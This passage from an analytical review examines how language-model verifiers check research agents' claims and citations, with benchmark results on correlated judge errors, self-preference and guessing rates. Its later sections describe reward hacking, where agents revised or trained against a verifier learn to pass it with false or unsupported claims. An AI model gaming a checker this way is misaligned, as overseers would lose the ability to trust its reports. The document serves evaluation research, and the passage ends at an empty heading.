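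The correct answers help identify verifiers that rely on shortcuts. A verifier that objects to every old document would catch the wrong answer but also reject the correct answer with the earlier date. A verifier that objects whenever a newer document on the same subject exists would also reject the document that has only been updated. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers but also objected to 43 of the 48 correct ones with an earlier date. The four verifiers in the main test rarely made that mistake.

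The verifier saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed any sentence in the abstracts that said one document replaced the other or that named the other document, so the verifier usually had to infer the replacement from how similar the texts were. A catch counted only if the verifier objected because of the replacement. Otherwise, a verifier that called the answer irrelevant would have received credit for finding an error it had missed.

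When given a line from the complete record, Gemma 4 caught 47 of the 48 wrong answers, and the other three verifiers caught all of them. A simple program that looks up each document in the record would have done as well.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record. In the 24 affected cases, the record now listed the replaced document as "in force", although the two texts still suggested otherwise. The table shows how many of these 24 wrong answers each verifier caught.

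| Verifier | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every verifier did worse with the faulty record than with no record. Gemini and Claude, for example, identified the email standard as out of date from the texts, but passed it when the record listed it as in force. The four verifiers missed a total of 77 wrong answers under the "in force" wording. In 75 of those cases they raised no objection, so a developer reading the verdicts would have had no sign that the texts and the record disagreed.

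These results allow a rough estimate of how complete a record has to be. If it contains a share c of all replacements, and the verifier catches every recorded replacement and a share g of the missing ones, the overall catch rate is

c + (1 − c)g.

Gemini caught 43 of the 48 wrong answers from the texts alone, and its g was 1/24. By this formula, Gemini would catch more with the record only if the record contained at least 89% of the replacements. The threshold is 93% for GPT-5.5 and about 65% for the other two. This assumes that g stays the same as the record becomes more complete, which the study didn't test.

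The "no replacement recorded" wording is true even when the record has a gap, but it didn't restore any verifier's performance to what it was with the texts alone. A warning that the record might omit replacements worked much better for three of the four verifiers. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5. Claude recovered all the catches it had lost, but there were only eight, too few for the improvement to be significant after correcting for multiple tests. Gemma recovered only five of the 13 it had lost.

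The warning also brought back false alarms on documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. The next table shows how many of these 48 correct answers each verifier rejected because it wrongly treated the cited document as no longer in force.

| Verifier | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Unverified note | Warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
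| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shah and colleagues infer that most of the verifiers went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record. They may be right, but the false alarms are weak evidence for this. The record describes an updated document in exactly the same words as a replaced one with a missing entry, so even a careful verifier that learned of the gaps would have reason to become more suspicious of both.

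In another run, the researchers let the verifier report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so in 14 of the 24 affected cases, Gemma in three, GPT-5.5 in two and Claude in none. The reply format therefore explains many of the cases in which Gemini passed a claim without mentioning a conflict. A developer could easily add this option and send the reported conflicts to a person.

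The results come from a single collection of technical standards, in which a new document often repeats much of the old one. In 33 of the 48 cases, the titles were nearly identical. In the 15 cases where the titles differed, the verifiers caught a smaller share from the texts alone: 13 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini, seven for Claude and two for Gemma. Amendments to contracts often look nothing like the original, so verifiers might miss more of them. The test also covered only the replacement of whole documents, whereas a new law may replace a single paragraph of an old one.

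The numbers are also small. When the researchers deleted a different set of 24 replacements, half of which were also in the first set, all four verifiers again caught fewer wrong answers with the faulty record. However, the size of Claude's drop depended heavily on which entries were missing. The number of wrong answers it caught fell from 17 to 9 in the main test, but only from 11 to 10 on 12 affected cases in the pilot. The evidence that a faulty record causes misses is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect on any one model.

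### True statements and a false conclusion

Two correct and well-sourced statements can still lead to a false conclusion. RFC 8210 is newer than RFC 6810, and both describe the same protocol. All four verifiers concluded from the texts that the newer document had replaced the older one. According to the publisher's index, RFC 8210 only updated RFC 6810, which remains in force. Shah and colleagues point out that RFC 8210 introduces a new version of the protocol, so a reader might reasonably prefer to cite it. But a report that said RFC 6810 had been replaced would be wrong, even if it cited both documents and otherwise described them correctly.

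A support check can easily miss an error in the step between two sentences, because it compares each sentence with a source.

Ben Avraham and colleagues tested whether graders notice bad reasoning. For each of ten questions, such as how a price cut would affect next month's sales, they produced a sound report and a flawed one from the same source material. The flawed reports were just as fluent, but they contained circular arguments, false equivalences, cherry-picked evidence and unsupported causal claims.

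On the DeepResearch Bench rubric, the flawed reports scored only about 9% lower on average, and several scored higher than the sound versions. The researchers' own verifier, which wrote questions to probe the reasoning and looked up evidence, lowered the scores by about 40%. This suggests a verifier can detect bad reasoning when instructed to look for it. But the test used only ten pairs of reports, and a lower score doesn't prove that the verifier found the planted flaws.

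### Citations added after the answer

A citation doesn't always show where a claim came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on that document to produce the statement. A model may write from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then attach a document that supports it. That citation is correct but not faithful, and it looks the same as one that is both. The term can be misleading because other researchers use "citation faithfulness" to mean support.

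As Wallat and colleagues note, a wrong answer can also have a correct citation, and faithfulness wouldn't prevent this. A model that relied on the invented papers about bixonimania would be citing them faithfully when it made a false claim.

Wallat and colleagues looked for citations added afterwards by testing Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer with sources. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to other documents that contained no relevant facts. They then repeated the question and counted how often the model cited the altered document for the same phrase.

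| Document to which they added the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model hadn't cited before | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model often seems to have matched words instead of finding evidence. The researchers had altered the documents to elicit unfaithful citations, so these figures don't show that 57% of its ordinary citations were unfaithful. They also tested only one model, now more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

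An agent that has already settled on an answer can keep searching until it finds a page that agrees. Suppose the answer is false and each page has a 5% chance of repeating the error. The chance that at least one of 20 independent pages repeats it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A verifier that sees only the cited page can't tell whether the agent passed over 19 others that disagreed. The agent's search log might record this, but a check of whether the cited page supports the claim usually doesn't include the log.

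### Scoring the quality of sources

One partial remedy is to score the sources as well as the claims. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates each cited page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria. Two graduate students rated 45 pages by hand, and the researchers compared the students' scores with a model's.

| Criterion | A page with the top score | Model's average error |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Fully answers the question | 0.56 |
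| Factual accuracy | Makes verifiable claims and cites support for them | 0.37 |
| Neutrality | Has a neutral tone and doesn't push one agenda | 0.50 |
| Freshness | Is recent, or fits the period in question | 0.91 |
| Ownership | Makes clear who owns and funds it | 0.54 |
| Author | Names an author with credentials that a reader can check | 0.44 |
| Domain authority | Is on a site with an established reputation | 0.41 |
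| Layout | Is readable, with no intrusive advertising | 0.46 |

Such scores can steer an agent away from anonymous blogs and advertising pages. They would also have counted against the papers on bixonimania, whose author and university didn't exist. But the model was least accurate on freshness, off by almost a full point on a five-point scale. The researchers drew the examples in the model's prompt from the 45 labeled pages, so its errors on new pages may be larger.

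A page with a high score for "factual accuracy" can cite its sources carefully and still repeat their errors. A page's age also doesn't reliably show whether it is still valid.

Authority scores are even cruder. Ben Avraham and colleagues have a model rate each website as a whole from 1 to 10, with the highest ratings for government agencies and leading universities. A retracted paper on *Nature*'s site therefore gets the same rating as a sound one. In their test with 15 false claims, some of the misleading pages were on the sites of the US National Institutes of Health, a university and *Time* magazine. Asking a model to rate the individual paper isn't reliable either. In Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, Thelwall reports that ChatGPT rated some retracted papers as high quality.

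Other criteria reward a variety of sources. *Super Research* (2026) measures whether a single source accounts for too many of a report's citations, and *DEER* (2025) has a criterion for "Reference Diversity". These criteria help expose a report that merely summarizes one document. But a report that cited *Nature*, *Forbes* and the central banks' scenarios would look diverse, although all three relied on the same study. A verifier would have to trace each cited page back to its own sources to discover that.

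Ranking sources by authority may not help at all when a finding is disputed. *Nature* published both critiques of the PIK study, so for almost four months its site carried the study and the evidence against it. An agent would have received the same authority score for citing either.

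## Can the verifier's own knowledge settle whether a claim is true?

A verifier can sometimes use facts it learned in training to recognize that a source is wrong, which a support check alone can't reveal. A model that learned of Pope Francis's death can reject a report that calls him the current pope, whatever page the report cites. This works only if the model learned the fact correctly and the fact hasn't changed since. If the model never learned the fact, it has to abstain or guess, and a verdict based on a guess looks the same as one based on knowledge.

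### Recent and obscure facts

A model's knowledge ends when its training data ends. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that was April 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. Without search tools, this model might reject a brief that gives EVgo's 2024 loss as the latest, because EVgo filed its 2025 figures in March 2026. But its training data couldn't include the quarterly loss that EVgo reported in May.

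The verifier may also lack older facts, especially ones that few pages mention. Suppose the only page about the footbridge gives 1911 instead of 1913. If the verifier learned anything about the bridge, it probably learned it from that page. It would then confirm the wrong year from memory, and its verdict would add no evidence beyond the citation.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how much models can recall about subjects such as business, health and law. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest listed accuracy, at 68%. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, so models probably know more of the facts in an ordinary report than this figure suggests. But even the best models have large gaps in their knowledge.

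### Guessing instead of abstaining

A gap does less harm if the model admits to it. Artificial Analysis measures this with a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator is every question the model didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October 2026 rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

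A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The next table shows what the October rates imply for 100 questions. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from that score and the model's hallucination rate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
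|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 49.9 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37.4 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but about a fifth of its full answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Argon is rarely wrong, but it gives no full answer to about half the questions. As a verifier, a model like Argon would send many claims to a person, while a model like Opus would decide more itself and make more mistakes.

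Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test. On the current version, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates come from models answering questions, and a model may guess more or less often when it judges a claim that someone else wrote. If a verifier can only pass or reject a claim, even a cautious model has to guess when it doesn't know whether the claim is true.

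### Verdicts on questions the verifier can't answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verifiers can recognize wrong answers to questions that they can't answer themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions, such as how a two-year lease of telephones affects a company's accounts, along with reference answers. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from an older test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer, marking it wrong if any part was wrong.

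Five of the six models then graded the answers as verifiers, with and without a correct reference written by a person. The table shows how closely their grades agreed with the people's, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level.

| Verifier | Questions it had answered correctly, no reference | Same questions, correct reference | Questions it had answered wrongly, no reference | Same questions, correct reference |
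|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every verifier did worse on the questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi 4's verdicts were close to chance. Those questions were presumably harder, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the results. Agreement rose sharply once the verifier had a correct answer to compare with, so the verifiers could do the comparison but had lacked the right answer.

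A reference helps only if it is correct. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five verifiers had a kappa of 0.46 without a reference and 0.69 with an expert's answer as the reference. A GPT-4o answer confirmed by people worked nearly as well (0.61), but an expert's answer altered to be wrong lowered kappa to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues also found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with the older test, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

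A developer usually can't tell in advance which questions a verifier can answer. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, so its verdicts were unreliable on almost a third of them. All six models date from 2024. Newer models would answer more of these questions correctly, which should make their verdicts better on average, but the results don't show whether their verdicts would also improve on the questions they still get wrong.

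Scores on another test, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024), have risen a lot. Verifiers choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. In the 2024 paper, GPT-4o did only slightly better than random guessing. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven newer models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score between 67% and 94%, depending on the model and the setting. These scores are all multiples of 1/154, so the newer models may have judged only 154 of the pairs. The full test has 350, and verifiers see each pair in both orders, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

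These gains carry over only partly to research reports. When a verifier is given two answers, one of them correct, it can look for the difference between them, but a report gives it a single claim. A model can also work out the answer to a math problem from the question, but it can't work out the year a footbridge opened by reasoning alone.

### Errors that models share

A developer might add a second verifier to catch false claims that the first misses. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of false claims, and a claim has to pass both. If their errors are independent, 1% of false claims pass both. If they miss exactly the same claims, 10% pass both, so the second verifier doesn't help.

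Most real cases lie between these extremes. If p is the miss rate of each verifier and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of false claims that pass both is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | False claims that pass both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.24 | 32 |
| 0.39 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 |

The two middle values come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured error correlations between verifiers that choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between different models was 0.24. Two Qwen verifiers that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. If misses on false claims were correlated to the same degree, three to five times as many false claims would pass both verifiers as if the misses were independent. A second verifier would still reduce the number of missed claims from 100 to between 32 and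 45.

It would also reject more true claims. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of them, and these errors are independent, 19% will be rejected by at least one of the two.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions.

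| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

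Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a verifier, treating its answers as correct. Each verifier overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong, and a weak verifier can mark down a report's correct claims for the same reason.

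The models in that study are now old, but two papers from 2026 found shared errors in larger panels of verifiers too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label about 1,000 items and found an average error correlation of 0.391. The number of independent verifiers that would provide as much evidence as k correlated ones is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten verifiers were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A developer who sees ten passes for a claim should therefore not treat them as ten separate confirmations.

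Shared training data is one obvious explanation for why verifiers make the same errors, since a model that learned a false claim from a widely copied page probably isn't the only one that did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic grader and found that both made errors in the same places. The paper lists several possible causes that its data can't separate, including shared training, overly literal reading of the criteria, and disagreement among the human labelers. Some wrong options in a multiple-choice test are also more tempting than others, for people as well as for models. And if a gold label is wrong, every verifier that gives the right answer appears to make the same error.

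A verifier can also share errors with the agent that wrote the report. If the agent writes something false from memory, a verifier that learned the same falsehood will pass it. A test with planted errors may therefore overstate how many of an agent's own errors a verifier will catch. The problem is smaller for facts the agent copied from a page, but the agent still uses what it learned in training to choose between conflicting pages.

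### Preference for a model's own answers

Self-preference is a verifier's tendency to rate its own output more favorably than other models' output of the same quality. In the test by Krumdick and colleagues, verifiers on average passed more wrong answers when grading their own than when grading other models' answers. This gap was especially large when they had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference. A correct reference from a person reduced the gap.

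Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own answers may be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises this problem with earlier work that asked a model whether its own text was better than another model's. Krumdick and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting only answers that people had marked as wrong. Even then, a model may find its own errors harder to spot because it still lacks the knowledge it lacked when answering, not because it favors its own style.

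The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that found verifiers favoring models from their own family, even when grading by a rubric. It also cites work linking self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, which would suggest that a verifier favors text resembling what it would have written. Some of the bias also comes from information about who wrote the text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the verifier's own or as another model's biases the verdict. A developer can easily remove such labels, but doing so doesn't change the text's style.

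### One fallible model checking another

Critics object that using one language model to verify another's report is circular. If people can't trust a model to write a true report, they have no reason to trust a similar model that calls the report true. Adding another model to check the verifier doesn't solve the problem, because people have no more reason to trust that model.

A fallible verifier can still be useful. Suppose 90% of a report's claims are true, and the verifier rejects 40% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Of every 100 claims, 85.5 true ones and 6 false ones pass on average, so the share of true claims rises modestly, from 90% to 93.4%. If the verifier shares so many of the writer's errors that it rejects only 5% of the false claims too, the share stays at 90%. The value of the check depends on the difference between the two rejection rates, and a developer has to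 measure both against answers that didn't come from the verifier.

Defenders of verifiers reply that checking can be easier than writing. Confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes less work than finding the two factors of 8,051. A verifier can likewise recalculate a percentage or notice that two paragraphs give different dates, even if it couldn't have written the report. But a claim such as "The footbridge opened in 1911" has no calculation to repeat. To judge it from memory, the verifier must know the year, which the agent also needed to know to write the sentence. Krumdick and colleagues found that verifiers did well on questions they couldn't answer only when they had a correct answer to compare with, which supports this distinction.

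Multiple-choice results can make recognition look easier than it is in practice. In Manrique and colleagues' test of Colombian law, the best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. The two scales differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options, whereas a verifier checking a report that wrongly gives 1911 doesn't see the correct year, 1913.

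A fresh context, like the one in Anthropic's Outcomes, may remove some bias because the agent's reasoning can't sway the verifier. Krumdick and colleagues found that seeing an earlier answer does affect judgment. When GPT-4o had to choose the correct one of two answers and received its own answer as a reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. Seeing its own answer reinforced what it already had right or wrong. But a fresh context doesn't change what the model learned in training, so a verifier that is the same model as the agent has learned the same false facts.

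A verifier from a different model family addresses this more directly, and the evidence shows that it helps. Errors were less correlated between different models (0.24) than between the two Qwen verifiers trained with different seeds (0.36 to 0.39), and Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies shared fewer errors than models from the same company. This favors pairing GPT with Claude, as Microsoft does in Critique, over having a model check its own work. But the difference Kim and colleagues found was small, and errors overlapped most among the most accurate models, which developers are most likely to choose. Those models also make fewer errors, so fewer false claims may pass both even if a larger share of their errors coincide.

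## What happens when agents revise or are trained until the verifier passes them?

A pass is weaker evidence that a claim is true if the agent could keep trying until the claim passed. Suppose 10% of an agent's claims are false, and a verifier passes 95% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. After a single check, about 1.2% of the passed claims are false. Now suppose the agent can resubmit each rejected claim unchanged up to four more times. Almost every true claim eventually passes, but so do 41% of the false ones, and the false share of the passed claims rises to 4.4%. The verifier is just as accurate on each check, but each resubmission gives a false claim another chance to pass.

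Training can have a similar effect. If a developer rewards a model for passing, the model learns to write what the verifier accepts, including the kinds of false claims that the verifier tends to miss.

### Checking a false claim five times

Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of catching a false claim in each round, and the agent never corrects the claim. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the claim gets through at least once in n rounds is 1 − 0.9^n.

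| Rounds | Chance of getting through at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |

In Anthropic's Outcomes, all criteria have to pass in the same round, so a false claim doesn't always get through when the verifier misses it once. If other criteria fail in the first two of five rounds, the false claim can get through only in the last three, and its chance of ending up in the finished report is 27%.

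If rounds are independent, the verifier may miss a claim it caught a round earlier. If it always misses the same 10% of false claims and always catches the rest, a false claim's chance of passing stays at 10% however many rounds there are. Real verifiers probably fall between these extremes. For example, 5% of false claims might always pass, while the verifier misses each of the others about 5.3% of the time in each round. It would catch 90% of false claims in the first round, but about 28% would pass within five rounds. Even if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, an agent can give a false claim another chance to pass by rewording it or citing another page.

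The loop does much less harm if the agent corrects its errors. If the rounds are independent and the agent fixes four out of five false claims sent back to it, only about 12% of false claims get through in five rounds. A developer can also have a fresh verifier check the finished report and send any failures to a person instead of back to the agent. That would cut the 41% to about 4% if the checks are independent, but it wouldn't catch claims that the verifier always misses.

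### What else changes in a revision

An agent may also damage other parts of the report while fixing a problem the verifier flagged. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave research agents feedback on one criterion that their first draft had failed, then compared that draft with the revised one on three sets of questions.

| Agent | Made the requested change | Covered criteria that then scored lower | Change in the share of cited claims with support |
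|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −10 to −17 points |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | −9 to −27 points |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −5 to −9 points |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | −4 to −6 points |

A verifier that checked only for the requested change would have passed more than 90% of these revisions, even though the sources supported a smaller share of the cited claims than before. Outcomes avoids part of this problem by rechecking every criterion each round, but it can't detect damage to anything the rubric leaves out.

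Revision can also make a report more accurate. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran LangChain's agent with three models on 50 tasks from *DRACO*. They had a model write feedback on gaps in the research, such as a topic that needed better sources, and instructed it not to restate the criteria, so the agents had to find most of the missing facts themselves. The table shows the agents' scores on the "factual accuracy" criteria.

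| Model | First report | Told only to reflect and revise | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2 | 40.0 | 50.7 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 53.8 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 69.2 |

One round of feedback raised all three scores by 8 to 14 points, while reflection alone did little. Experts had supplied the facts in these criteria, so the gain is evidence that the revised reports contained more correct facts. But each model's revised reports also failed 16% to 20% of the factual criteria that its first reports had met. The scores are also weak evidence of whether the other claims the agents added are accurate, because few of *DRACO*'s criteria penalize errors.

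### A citation reward, step by step

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a verifier scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Unlike in a revision loop, the verifier errors that matter most are the consistent ones. A verifier's random misses largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but if it misses the same kind of false claim every time, the model is rewarded whenever it makes one.

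Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an eight-billion-parameter research agent this way on 71,680 reports. Half of the reward came from a rubric and 20% from the quality of the citations. The rest depended on the output format and the number of searches. They calculated the citation score as follows:

1. Software splits the report into claims. Text inside a citation tag becomes a cited claim, and the remaining text becomes uncited claims.
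2. For recall, a verifier compares each cited claim with the text the agent retrieved from the cited sources. It gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. An uncited claim gets 0 if it needs a citation and 1 if it doesn't.
3. For precision, the verifier gives 1 if the cited text contains any key point of the claim, and 0 if it is irrelevant. Uncited claims get 1.
4. The score for each claim is the F1 of its recall and precision, and the report gets the average.

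The citation reward is 0.6 times this average plus 0.4 times a score for the number, validity and placement of the citations. The table gives the F1 for three claims about the footbridge. The footbridge opened in 1913, but the history page gives the year as 1911.

| Claim in the report | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The footbridge opened in 1911 (cites the page) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The iron footbridge opened in 1911 (cites the page, which doesn't mention iron) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
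| The footbridge opened in 1913 (no citation) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The citation reward gives full credit to the false claim and none to the true one, so the agent has no incentive to doubt the page.

The rubric doesn't fully make up for this. Over half of its criteria are factual, and the verifier sees supporting documents for them, so a report can lose reward for getting a listed fact wrong. But Zhu and colleagues built the criteria from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, and the agent searched the same material during training. A report that repeats an error from that material could therefore score higher on both the rubric and citations.

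Training improved the agent's sourcing. On a test of scientific questions, citation precision rose from 83.9% to 91.5% and citation recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. The agent's average over three tests of report quality rose from 60.8 to 68.3. None of these figures measures how many of the agent's claims were true before and after training.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether their rubrics could detect false claims by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The rubrics failed to score the original above the altered version in 46 cases (6%), compared with 99 for rubrics written without the team's method. But the researchers chose these errors without regard to what the rubrics would miss. Training favors errors that don't lower the model's reward, so the miss rate could be higher for errors that survive training.

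### What happens to accuracy

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a verifier's errors build up. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using rubric scores from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the reward. Every 25 steps, three leading models regraded the criteria that Qwen had newly received credit for. The table shows the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three rejected.

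| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini didn't change during the training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it had agreed with the three leading models on 83% of criteria. By the end of training, most of the new credit it gave was wrong. A developer who had tested it only before training would have trusted the later scores too much.

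The model still improved overall. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the stronger verifier, it reached 0.316.

The same three leading models also rated medical answers from before and after training with the stronger verifier, this time without the rubric and on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was assigned to including content, and less than 4% to criteria that required the verifier to check that the content was correct.

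The drop in correctness may come mostly from length. The answers nearly tripled in length during training, and the scale gives a 5 for one or two errors and a 3 for three or four, regardless of length. Answers that met more of the criteria for including content tended to contain more false claims, but not a larger proportion of false claims. A reader would still see more errors. The study also used models as judges and did only one training run per set-up.

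*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divergence with newer Qwen3 models. As training against GPT-4o-mini continued, the score a stronger verifier gave the largest model on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Leaving out a random 30% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time, reduced the drop only to 18.0 points, and leaving out 50% reduced it to 16.4.

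### Rewards that improve accuracy

Rewarding a model for supported sentences can make it say less. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize the share of its sentences that the supplied passages supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the responses shrank from 74 words to 14, and the proportion of text copied from the passages nearly doubled. A separate measure of whether the responses contained the known correct answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model made more false claims.

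The researchers then gave credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself and that added something to the question. Across four models and five sets of questions, the unsupported share of the sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the answers contained more supported ones.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for support with rewards for rubric coverage. Its support check uses a supplied document, or general knowledge if there is none, so it comes closer to measuring factual accuracy than a citation check does. These are the results for Qwen3-4B.

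| Reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, rubric and a comparison with the original model's answer | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Each reward alone improved one measure and worsened the other. Combining them improved both, and did so again in a second model based on Llama. Training an agent on a completeness rubric alone is therefore likely to produce longer reports with more unsupported statements.

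The clearest gain in accuracy comes from making the reward depend partly on whether the answer is correct. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on questions with known short answers. A wrong answer received 0, however good its citations were. A right answer received at least 0.7, and up to 0.3 more for identifying the intermediate facts and citing pages that supported them.

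On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, the larger agent's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 24.8%. An agent rewarded only for right answers scored 18.9%, so the citation reward helped. It was safe to use because a false answer with a matching source earned nothing. Unlike DeepRubric's citation reward, this method needs a known answer for every training question.

### Are invented citations a product of training?

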